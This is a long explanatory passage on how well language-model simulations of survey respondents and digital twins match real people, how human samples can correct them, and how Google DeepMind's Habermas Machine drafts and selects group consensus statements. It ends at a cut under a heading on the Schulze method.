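Simulation has done much better at predicting how a message changes opinion. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then ask them all the same question. The difference between the groups' average answers is the treatment effect. For *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 such experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 answer as a sample of Americans who had read each text, and predicted each effect from the difference between the groups' average simulated answers.

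*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper on the project by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the effects GPT-4 predicted and the actual effects. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 that they are unrelated. GPT-4's predictions equalled or beat the accuracy of human forecasters. Many of the studies were published after GPT-4's training data ended, so it can't have memorized all the results.

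*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result for one large experiment about emotions and gender. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the observed effects, compared with 0.87 for the forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for those of GPT-3.5, the previous model.

It may seem odd that a model could predict a change in opinion without knowing the level, but a constant error disappears when one average is subtracted from another. If the true averages are $\mu_1$ with the message and $\mu_0$ without it, and the model adds the same error $b$ to both, then

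$$(\mu_1+b)-(\mu_0+b)=\mu_1-\mu_0.$$

A simulated poll can be wrong about how many people support a policy but right about how much a leaflet changes that support. Suppose a leaflet raises real support from 40% to 46%, and a simulation puts support at 60% before and 66% after. Both simulated levels are 20 points too high, but the 6-point increase is correct. The operator also includes the leaflet in the prompt, so the model has the new information. The estimated change will be wrong if the simulation's error differs between the two conditions, for instance because a well-written argument shifts the model's answers more than it shifts people's.

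A high correlation between simulated and real effects doesn't show that the simulated effects are the right size, because doubling all of them would leave the correlation unchanged. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects, but with distorted sizes. They recovered only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a message persuades young people but annoys old people. A ministry could reasonably use simulation to choose which of ten leaflets to test on people, but it would have less reason to trust a simulation about which readers a leaflet would put off.

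### Differences between groups

Verasight's election simulation usually showed correctly which of two groups leaned further towards the Democrats, but it made the differences between groups too small. The simulated differences had a correlation of 0.79 with those in the CNN Voter Poll. The largest errors were among young people, independents who leaned to neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024. GPT-3 also did poorly with pure independents, probably for the same reason, which is that the backstory contains little that bears on their vote.

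A simulated poll can closely match a real poll's totals and still be far off for subgroups. In Verasight's first test, described in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, the simulated totals came within 4 points of the real ones on frequently asked political questions, but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Verasight later built the best simulation it could. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that this simulation got the overall pattern of partisan opinion right on a few prominent political questions, but got most other topics and the subgroup figures wrong.

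Pew's simulation was especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults, and it tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups, according to *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and colleagues, 2026). Verasight's Senate forecast understated those differences. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, and found that the models exaggerated group differences on some topics and understated them on others. The groups that differed most in the simulated answers were rarely the ones that differed most in the real surveys. The models were also less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work.

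Ratto also found that the models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's average answer. In the earlier example, the two groups' true approval rates were 45% and 65%, and the simulation missed each by 15 points. Giving both groups the overall rate of 53% would have missed them by 8 and 12 points. An operator without a survey wouldn't know the overall rate, so they couldn't use this method instead of simulation. But anyone who already has a survey total may get worse group estimates by asking a model to break it down than by using the total for every group.

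*Necessary for What?* (2026), which used two American surveys, reports that models made groups look more alike than they are. The models kept differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. Ratto found nearly the opposite on some questions, where differences in access to services and other lived experience disappeared and differences by education, sex and race grew. The studies used different surveys and prompts, and nobody has yet worked out which of these explains the disagreement, so an operator can't yet tell in advance whether a simulated difference between two groups is too large or too small.

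### The spread of answers

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT adopt different personas and rate its warmth toward 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. The average ratings closely matched those in the 2016–2020 ANES, but the simulated ratings varied much less than the real ones. The relationships between people's characteristics and their ratings often differed too. The same prompt also gave different results over a three-month period, so other researchers might not be able to reproduce the findings.

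Simulated answers that vary less than real ones cause problems even when the average is right. The number of participants an experiment needs rises with the square of the standard deviation. A researcher who planned an experiment from simulated answers with half the true standard deviation would recruit a quarter of the participants needed and would probably fail to detect the effect.

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Chuyao Wang, 2026) examines how much of the backstory a model uses. Wang took 685 people from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey, an academic survey based on random samples, and simulated their answers to 42 questions. For each question, Wang calculated the correlation between the simulated and real country averages. The median correlation was −0.03 when the backstory contained only gender, age and birth year,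 and 0.52 when it also named the country.

Richer backstories did not consistently improve the results. The median was 0.44 with the full profile of 20 facts and again 0.52 with only the country name. Wang concludes that the model answers from an assumption about the country, and that details about the person do little to change it. This assumption might come from real survey results in the training text or from national stereotypes, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

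Wang then compared the simulation with a method that uses no language model and estimates each country's average from its neighbours' averages. This method ranked the countries about as well as the simulation did, with a median correlation of 0.55, but its estimates of the averages themselves were far more accurate. With every question rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its median error was 0.056, compared with 0.180 for the simulation, and it was closer on 41 of the 42 questions. The method needs survey results from the neighbouring countries, but an organisation filling a gap in an international survey would normally have them.

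Within countries, the simulated answers barely correlated with those of the real people whose profiles the model had received, with a median correlation below 0.03 in the main tests. A simple statistical model using five demographic facts reached 0.21, although it had the advantage of being trained on the real answers.

Some of the errors came from the answer format. On 11 questions the simulation ranked the countries backwards, most severely on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Ten of those 11 had scales on which a low number meant agreement, and the prompt did not explain this. When Wang labeled both ends of the scale in words, the reversal mostly disappeared. The median correlation within countries also rose, but only from 0.01 to 0.08 on the 22 questions in that test.

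These results all come from two small open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Wang's exact figures probably don't apply to the leading models, and Opus 4.6 may not ignore a backstory to the same extent.

The reliance on a country label resembles what other researchers have found with labels for social groups. Wang cites a 2025 study by Angelina Wang (a different author), Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson, which found that a model prompted with an identity gave a narrower range of views than the group holds. The answers could also resemble how outsiders portray a group more than how its members answer for themselves. A simulation with this fault could misrepresent a minority even if it included the right number of minority respondents, and weighting would not help.

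### Whole respondents

The measure that Kumagae and Kaneko proposed in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* compares whole respondents instead of single questions. They call it the respondent coverage gap. They treat a person's answers to 100 questions as a point in space, so that people who answer alike are close together. They then calculate

$$\text{RCG}=\frac{d^{95}_{H\to G}}{d^{95}_{H\to H}}$$

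The gap is the ratio of two distances. The numerator is the distance within which 95% of human respondents ($H$) have a simulated respondent ($G$), and the denominator is the distance within which 95% have another human respondent. If these are 0.25 and 0.20, the gap is 1.25. A second sample of real people, used in place of the simulated respondents, should score 1, and it did when Kumagae and Kaneko tested one.

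| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Second sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model that links pairs of answers | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws from the human percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same six, with their percentages corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

In the main tests, all six language models did worse than even the independent draws. But the draws and the statistical model were both based on answers from the same people used for scoring, so someone without a survey couldn't use either. The table shows how far the simulated respondents are from real ones, but it doesn't show that a cheaper substitute for simulation exists.

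The ranking also depends on the set-up. The main tests used small or inexpensive models and included at most three of a simulated respondent's earlier answers in the prompt. When Kumagae and Kaneko included all the earlier answers, every model improved, and two did better than the independent draws on one of the surveys. Larger models from OpenAI and Google did very slightly better than the draws on the ANES. No language model in any setting beat the statistical model that linked the answers.

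Adding more simulated respondents closes the gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 humans, three open models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while the independent draws reached 1.00. Kumagae and Kaneko estimate that these models would need at least 500,000 to reach 1.00.

Some models, such as Llama-3.3-70B, simulated people close to the typical respondent and left out the unusual ones. On the ANES, others, including GPT-5.4-nano, simulated people unlike anyone in the human sample. Making the answers more varied can't fix both problems, because it would push the second group's simulated people even further from real ones.

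### Why averages can be right when individuals are wrong

A person's answer to a survey question has a part that the backstory predicts and a part that it doesn't:

$$y_i=f(x_i)+e_i$$

Here $x_i$ is what the backstory says about person $i$, and $f(x_i)$ is the average answer of everyone who fits it. The remainder $e_i$ comes from everything else about the person and from inconsistency in how people answer the same question. The remainders average to zero over the population, so a model that gave everyone exactly $f(x_i)$ would get the population average right even if no real person had given any of its answers. Suppose half the people who fit a backstory rate the police at 20 on a feeling thermometer and half at 80. A model that answers 50 for all of them matches their average but misses each person's rating by 30 points.

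*Answering the persona, not the person* provides evidence that models tend toward the typical answer for a profile rather than the answer of the particular person behind it. Suchecki and Florès used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to simulate 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, and compared the simulated answers with the real ones. The models' answers had correlations of 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated typical answer for the profile, compared with only 0.44 for the real people's answers. The models' correlations with the particular person's answers were 0.28 and 0.26. Even a perfect guess from the profile would have reached only about 0.44, because the profiles explained 19% of the variance in real answers.

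Their figures also help explain why some studies find simulated opinion too uniform and others find the differences between groups too large. The table below sets the total variance of the human answers at 100. The second and third rows are approximations based on the shares that Suchecki and Florès report.

| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance the profile explains | 19 | 62 | 47 |
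| Other variance | 81 | 27 | 17 |
| Total | 100 | 89 | 64 |

Both models' answers varied less overall than real people's answers, but depended far more on the respondent's profile. Simulated respondents with the same profile answered too similarly, while those with different profiles could differ too much.

Simulated polls are more likely to get percentages wrong than averages on a scale. A simulated respondent who must pick one option cannot choose a point in between, and if the model always picks the most common answer for a profile, a modest lead becomes unanimity. In Pew's real poll, "China gains more" was the most popular answer to the trade question, at 42%. If it was also the most popular among nearly every type of person, a model that chose the likeliest answer for each would report something close to the 98% in Pew's simulation. This can't explain all of the simulation's errors.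 It had 88% of Americans saying that India was getting stronger, when only 30% thought so, and the model may have been wrong about the typical answer to that question.

Recording the probability of each option, as Argyle and colleagues did in their voting study, avoids rounding a likely answer up to a certain one, if the probabilities are right. Running the model repeatedly for the same profile helps much less. Suchecki and Florès found that the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation in human answers that the profile left unexplained. To capture more of the differences between people with the same profile, an operator has to collect more information from each person.

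## Copies of real people, and correction with a human sample

An operator can add more human data to a simulation in two ways. The first is to collect much more information about each person in advance, from their earlier answers or an interview, and use it to build a digital twin. The second is to ask a small sample of people the new question and use their answers to correct the model's predictions for everyone else. Only the second method uses people's actual answers to the new question, since a twin's answer is still a prediction.

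### Twins built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built the best-known set of twins in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They recruited 1,052 American adults from an opt-in panel, with quotas for age, race, party and other traits. Each person talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a script and made up its own follow-up questions. The script began by asking for the person's life story and moved on to subjects such as race and arrests. It came from an existing study, the American Voices Project, so the researchers could not tailor it to the questions they later used for testing.

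The participants then answered a personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To create a twin, the researchers put a person's interview transcript, survey answers or both into the prompt and told the model to imitate that person. They withheld the person's answer to the survey question they were testing, and dropped 27 GSS questions that the interview had more or less covered. The latest version of the paper uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each method's answer matched the person's own GSS answer.

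| Basis of the prediction | Matched the person's answer | As a share of the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

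The last column shows each score divided by 79.5%, the rate at which people repeated their own answers. The reasoning is that a twin shouldn't be expected to match a person's answers more closely than the person does when asked again. The often-quoted 85% is the same kind of ratio, from an earlier version of the study.

The ratio can mislead because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%. That method falls about 20 percentage points short of people's own consistency. The best twins gained two-thirds of those points, while using demographic facts gained only one point. Scores can also exceed 100%. Suppose a person says yes 80% of the time and no 20% of the time. Their answers on two occasions will agree 68% of the time, but a twin that always says yes will match them 80% of the time and so score 118%.

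Many of the correct answers came fairly directly from the interviews. Park and colleagues estimate that the transcripts contained an explicit answer to about one in ten GSS questions and grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Much shorter interviews would have worked nearly as well. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

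A conventional statistical model that used people's demographics and other survey answers matched the best twins, at 72.6%. But it had to learn from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. The main argument for building twins is that they could make predictions without any answers to that question.

The interviews did not help predict what people did with money. In the economic games, predictions from the twins based on both sources were off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing the group's average choice would have been off by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. The twins also overstated the effects in the five experiments, typically by a factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 for twins with only demographic facts. The spread of GSS answers was 87% of the human spread for the twins based on both sources and 70% for those with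 only demographic facts. Despite these improvements, matching individuals fairly often does not guarantee accurate percentages, as Pew's twins showed.

Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, after the data collection and first analyses but before the paper's revisions. The participants answered the GSS right after the interview, so the test gives little evidence of how well a twin matches a person whose opinions change over months or years.

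### The same method on less familiar questions

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for making digital twins. They paid 2,058 Americans to answer 500 questions each over several weeks, covering demographics, personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and classic experiments on judgement. The sessions took each person about two and a half hours in total.

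The twins, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, answered the classic experiments and a pricing exercise with 71.7% accuracy. People repeating the same tasks scored 81.7%, and random guessing scored 59.2%. Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 83%. These figures are not comparable with those from the GSS test, which counted exact matches.

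The twins reproduced about half of the behavioural effects that the human participants showed. Many of the failures arose because the twins gave more sensible or better-informed answers than people did. One question offered a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but protected against a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of people refused it, compared with 4% of twins. Another experiment tested whether an irrelevant number sways people's guesses about how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Nearly 99% of the twins gave the correct answer, so the irrelevant number had almost no effect on them.

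In a larger follow-up, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people to 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing misinformation, and asked their twins the same questions. Using new studies reduced the risk that the model had been trained on the results.

| What the prompt contained | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
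|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers barely improved accuracy over 14 demographic facts, but they did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins sort people from low to high. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen with an example in which two people with the same demographic profile rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic simulations might give 3 for both, while twins given all 500 answers might give 3 and 5. Each answer is still one point off, but the twins put the people in the right order. Even so, a correlation of 0.2 is weak, and newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not do better overall. Peng and colleagues calculate that averaging all the twins'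 answers to a question estimated the human average about as well as asking ten people.

These results look much worse than the GSS results, where adding the interview and survey answers to the prompt raised accuracy by 12 points. The two tests used different models and measures, but how closely the earlier information relates to the new question probably matters more. Someone who has talked for two hours about family, work, religion and politics has covered many of the GSS topics. A personality questionnaire reveals less about their views on an algorithm that screens job applicants. Park and colleagues similarly say that an interview about fashion would not be worth collecting to predict views on exercise.

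A test in Taiwan shows how much this varies between subjects, even within a single survey. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a telephone survey of 1,206 people after the 2024 elections. Models received five demographic facts about each respondent and their answers to 28 questions, then predicted their answers to 14 others. The best of three open models got 52.1% exactly right. Choosing the most common answer to each question would have scored 46.6%, and a statistical model trained on other respondents scored 58.3%. The prompts also included the population's answer percentages for each question, so the language models had more help than the description "zero-shot" suggests.

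The three language models were least accurate on Taiwan's central political dispute, whether to move towards independence or unification with China. Their average accuracy was 23% on that question, compared with 67% on which party would best improve welfare, where party loyalty largely determines people's answers. The sovereignty question was harder partly because its 11-point scale left more room for error, but the statistical model scored 56% on the same scale. Ku and colleagues tested whether safety training had made the language models evasive about sovereignty by trying versions with the training's effects removed. One model improved on this question and another got worse, so that explanation remains doubtful.

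*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every digital twin as "by design a lossy representation" that only has to be close enough to be useful. A twin may be close enough for one question but not another, and an operator can find out only by putting each new question to some real people.

### Correcting the model's average error

An operator who has surveyed some people can use their answers to correct a model's estimate as well as to test the model. Suppose a city council wants to know what share of residents support a congestion charge, and a model's predictions for 5,000 residents put support at 60%. The council then asks 500 other residents, chosen at random, and 45% support the charge. The model had predicted 59% for the same 500, so it overstated their support by 14 points. The council therefore subtracts 14 from 60 and reports 46%.

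Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. If $Y$ is a person's real answer and $\hat Y$ is the model's prediction of it, then the average of $Y$ in the population always equals the average of $\hat Y$ plus the average of $Y-\hat Y$. The council can estimate the first part from $N$ people for whom it has only predictions, and the second from the $n$ people it asked:

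$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(Y_j-\hat Y_j\right)$$

This estimate has no systematic error even if the model is badly biased, provided the people asked are a random sample of the population the predictions cover. If opponents of the charge are less willing to respond, the estimate will be wrong in the same way as an ordinary poll. The Public Sentiment Institute instead added AI agents to the real respondents, a method in which each extra agent pulls the result further towards the model prior.

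Removing the bias does not necessarily make the estimate more precise. Its variance, which measures how much it would change by chance from one sample to another, is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-\hat Y)}{n}.$$

Predictions cost little, so the council can generate enough of them to make the first term very small. The second term depends on how closely the predictions track individual people's answers. If they track them badly, $Y-\hat Y$ varies more than $Y$ does, and the council would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the model. Suppose the predictions are as spread out as the real answers but have a correlation of only 0.3 with them. With 500 people and 5,000 predictions, the variance would be 50% higher than with the 500 human answers alone, so the estimate would be only as precise as one based on 333 human answers.

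The remedy is to multiply every prediction by a weight $\lambda$. A weight of 0 leaves only the human answers, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. With $N=kn$ predictions and a correlation of $r$ between prediction and answer, the weight that minimises the variance is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{r\,\sigma_Y}{\sigma_{\hat Y}\,(1+1/k)},$$

where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_{\hat Y}$ are the standard deviations of the answers and the predictions. Substituting this weight reduces the variance from $\sigma_Y^2/n$ to

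$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{k\,r^2}{k+1}\right).$$

An ordinary poll would need a larger sample to be this precise. Its size, called the effective sample size, is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n(k+1)}{k(1-r^2)+1}.$$

The table applies the formula to 500 people.

| Correlation $r$ | With 5,000 predictions | With unlimited predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.197 (average in the 19 twin studies) | 518 | 520 |
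| 0.3 | 545 | 549 |
| 0.7 | 902 | 980 |

At a correlation of 0.3, 5,000 predictions are equivalent to surveying 45 extra people, and millions more predictions would add the equivalent of only about four more people. At a correlation of 0.7, the 5,000 predictions are equivalent to surveying about 400 extra people, which would be a substantial saving.

### Why a correct average may save nothing

A simulation can exactly match the average and spread of people's opinions even if its predictions for individuals have zero correlation with their actual answers. Suppose four people rate a policy from 0 to 100, and two models predict each person's rating.

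| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rating | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50 | |
| Model A | 40 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Model B | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 70 | 1 |

Model A predicts the right four ratings but assigns them to the wrong people. Its average is exactly right, but its predictions can't reduce the number of people a pollster needs to ask. Model B overstates every rating by 20 points. Used alone, it would give a badly wrong poll result, but a small human sample would reveal the error, and subtracting it would make the predictions exact.

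The usual tests of silicon sampling, which compare averages and percentages, would favour Model A. These tests suit researchers who plan to replace human respondents entirely, but those who want to survey fewer people also need to know the correlation.

### Twelve experiments and no saving

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, call the property that such a researcher needs statistical substitutability. Their study, from September 2026, sets four tests:

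1. Do the twins reproduce the human average or effect?
2. Do they predict which people differ from the average?
3. Can a realistic number of human answers and predictions match the precision of a full human study?
4. Does a correction learned from one population hold in another?

They reconstructed 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data, each comparing two groups who read different versions of a question. A twin might appear to predict individuals just by reacting to the version it was given, so they subtracted each group's average before calculating the correlations.

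The median correlation was 0.028, and the correlation exceeded 0.10 in only two experiments. In an experiment on framing, which tests whether people take more risks when a choice mentions losses instead of gains, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for twins. Effects this close would count as a success in most simulation studies, but the correlation was 0.003. The highest correlation, 0.260, came from an experiment in which the twins' effect was in the wrong direction.

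Wang and colleagues then imagined a study that had recruited only 90% of the people it planned for, and checked whether twins could make up the difference. Even with unlimited predictions, this requires

$$r^2>1-0.9,$$

or a correlation of at least 0.32. To replace half of the participants, the correlation would have to exceed 0.71. None of the 12 experiments reached even the lower figure. In 500 trials of each experiment at its original size, the twins never made up the missing 10%. In a much smaller hypothetical study, with 114 people out of a planned 128, they did so in 17.8% of trials for the best experiment and at most 3% for the others.

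These twins came from one small model, and the classic experiments may depend on quirks that no personality questionnaire would reveal. Wang and colleagues therefore tested six models, including GPT-5.4, on an easier case. American partisans rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them, so party membership bore directly on the answers. The correlations were mostly higher, but the best model's average was only 0.22, and no model reduced the variance by more than 6.9%. GPT-5.4 predicted individuals best, while Alibaba's Qwen3.8 came closest to the human averages.

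The fourth test was inconclusive because there were no human answers to check the results against. Wang and colleagues applied corrections learned from the partisans to the Twin-2K-500 participants, who had never answered these questions. An organisation that reuses a correction from last year or from another country would also have no human answers to check its results against.

### When twins could save interviews

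Other researchers are more optimistic about combining people and models. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) developed the "mixed subjects design", which treats human answers as the standard, and showed how a useful correlation between human and model answers reduces the number of participants needed. Krsteski and colleagues (2026) compared ways of using a fixed number of human answers. Wang and colleagues draw on that work to suggest that human answers may sometimes be more useful for correcting a model's output than for training it further. This work is consistent with the 12 experiments, because the method can save human answers when the correlation is high, and in those experiments it was very low.

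Twins may help more with ordinary opinion questions. On GSS questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 between people and their best twins. They estimated it for the attitudes underlying the answers, which usually gives a higher figure than comparing the answers directly. If the direct correlation were also 0.64, a sample of 500 people combined with 5,000 twins would give an estimate about as precise as one from 800 people.

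However, the 5,000 twins would be expensive, because each requires an interview with a real person. At the $60 per person that Park and colleagues paid for the interview and first round of surveys, 5,000 twins would cost $300,000, for a gain equivalent to about 300 respondents on one question. Wang and colleagues leave the cost of building the twins out of their calculations, so the real savings would be smaller than their already modest figures. An operator could recover the expense by reusing the twins for many questions, but the interviews would become more out of date over time.

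## How the Habermas Machine writes a statement for a group

The Habermas Machine starts with each person's fresh opinion on the question at hand, which a digital twin lacks. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind built the system and tested it on British adults. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. They compare it to a mediator who talks to each party in private and then proposes something they might all accept.

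### What the participants do

Groups usually had five members and discussed three questions in about an hour. One question was whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each discussion has five steps:

1. Participants take five minutes to write their opinions in private. They may write 10 to 200 words, and the average was 65.
2. The machine writes several group statements based on the opinions. Participants rate how strongly they endorse each one and how well it is argued, and then rank them.
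3. A voting rule combines the rankings and selects a winner. Each participant writes a critique of it, again in private.
4. The machine writes revised statements based on the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. Participants rate and rank these too.
5. Participants choose between the winners of the two votes.

Participants know that an algorithm wrote the statements. They don't read each other's opinions, so they learn what the others think only from the machine's text.

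*Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the paper's supplementary material, reports that each vote usually includes four statements. The machine discards many more drafts before people vote.

### How the machine drafts and selects

The machine consists of two language models, both adapted from DeepMind's Chinchilla. The larger one, with 70 billion parameters, writes 16 drafts from a prompt containing the question and everyone's opinions. The drafts differ because the model picks words at random according to their probabilities.

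The smaller one, with 1.4 billion parameters, is the personalised reward model. It receives the question, one participant's opinion and one draft, and produces a score for how much that participant would like the draft. If two drafts score $s_a$ and $s_b$, the predicted chance that the participant prefers the first is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_a-s_b)}}.$$

For example, if one participant's scores for two drafts are 1.2 and 0.4, the predicted chance that the participant prefers the first draft is 69%. With five participants and 16 drafts, the reward model produces 80 scores. The machine turns these into a predicted ranking for each participant, and the voting rule picks a winner from the five rankings. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay on the system, describes this step as a simulated election.

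Each simulated election produces one statement. To offer participants four statements, the machine runs the procedure four times, writing 64 drafts. It does the same after the critiques, so participants see eight of the 128 drafts written for each question.

### The 2022 forerunner

Much of the design comes from an earlier DeepMind project, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), in which Chinchilla wrote consensus statements for groups of four or five people. Participants rated the statements but did not critique them. For training, the researchers used the model's own attempts, as judged by participants, instead of hiring people to write example statements.

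At first they gave the untrained model a few sentences about a citizens' jury, followed by the question and the opinions. Participants rated each statement for quality and for agreement, on scales from 1 to 7. The two ratings had different uses:

- The quality ratings trained the writer. Bakker and colleagues had it imitate statements with an average quality above 5. They deliberately ignored agreement at this stage, because they wanted the drafts to keep taking different positions.
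- The agreement ratings trained the reward model. When a participant rated one statement more than a point above another, the reward model learned to predict that preference from what the participant had written.

The researchers then collected a second round of ratings with the improved models. This raised the reward model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, and they did not collect a third round.

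Participants rated every statement twice, and Bakker and colleagues dropped the ratings of people who were too inconsistent, leaving 1,028 of the 1,524 people who took part in training. Some of those excluded were probably not paying attention, but others may have had unsettled views, and the reward model was not trained on their ratings.

### Whether the opinions affect the text

A model could write statements that people agree with while making little use of what they wrote. To test this, Bakker and colleagues sometimes withheld one or two opinions in a group of five from the model, without telling anyone. People whose opinions were withheld rated their agreement with the statement 0.47 points lower, on average, than people whose opinions the model received. Both sets of people rated the statement's quality about the same.

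The opinions therefore affect the text, though half a point on a seven-point scale is a modest difference. It may be small because someone else in the group had often made a similar point. A well-written, moderate statement may also appeal to most people, whatever opinions they wrote.

One statement, which the researchers picked at random from those on divisive questions, was about speed limits. One participant wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths. Another was happy with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. A third thought the limits were mainly fine. The model wrote that limits were "currently appropriate", although the first two participants wanted reductions. It also called for stricter enforcement near schools and proposed educating people about fuel efficiency and pollution.

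The model left out both requests for lower limits. It kept the first participant's reasons but used them to support an education campaign that nobody had suggested.

In a comparison by Bakker and colleagues, participants still preferred their favourite machine-written statement to their favourite opinion from another group member 65% of the time. This was a fairly easy test for the statements, because the opinions were not written to win agreement.

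### Training the Habermas Machine

Tessler and colleagues trained their system on data from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions. According to *Habermas Machine*, the model that writes the statements went through three rounds of training, each on about 5,000 examples. It also learned to revise a statement in response to critiques.

Tessler and colleagues now trained the reward model mainly on rankings. A participant who ranks four statements gives a preference for each of six pairs, so each ranking provides six training examples. They also trained the model to predict whether participants would consider a statement well written.

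It is not entirely clear how much each part of the system contributes. In the 2022 study, training the model that writes the statements raised agreement more than selecting among its drafts did. For the Habermas Machine, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* attributes most of the system's success to the simulated election.

Tessler and colleagues also tested how well Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer and much larger Google model, could predict people's rankings without being trained for the task. It did better than chance but worse than the small reward model, which suggests that the reward model learned something useful from the human rankings. A leading model of 2026 might do better than Gemini 1.5 Pro did.

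### From adding scores to counting votes

The 2022 system had no election. It combined the predicted agreement of the group's members, $u_1$ to $u_n$, into a single score for each draft:

$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha}+u_2^{1-\alpha}+\dots+u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The operator chooses $\alpha$, which sets how much the least satisfied people count. At $\alpha=0$, $W$ is the ordinary average of the scores. At $\alpha=1$, a separate formula applies, and $W$ is the $n$th root of the product of the scores. As $\alpha$ grows, $W$ approaches the lowest score in the group.

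Suppose the predicted agreement of five people with one draft is 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2, and with another it is 5 for everyone. The first draft has the higher average (6 against 5), but the second has the higher minimum (5 against 2). The value of $\alpha$ therefore determines whether four people's high scores can outweigh one person's low score.

Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the versions they tried. They suggest that selecting by the average already raised agreement among the strongest dissenters, leaving little for the other versions to improve.

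Adding people's scores together assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* questions this assumption and warns that participants could gain influence by exaggerating. The Habermas Machine uses only the order of each person's scores, so everyone's predicted ballot counts equally, however forcefully they write.

The disadvantage is that rankings don't show how strongly people feel. In the example, four of the five people rank the first draft higher, so it wins, even though the fifth strongly dislikes it and everyone could have accepted the second. An operator could choose a rule that gives minorities more weight, but would then have to decide how much. Palomo Hernández, of the Scuola Normale Superiore in Italy, has studied the norms and values built into the machine's design.

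### The Schulze method

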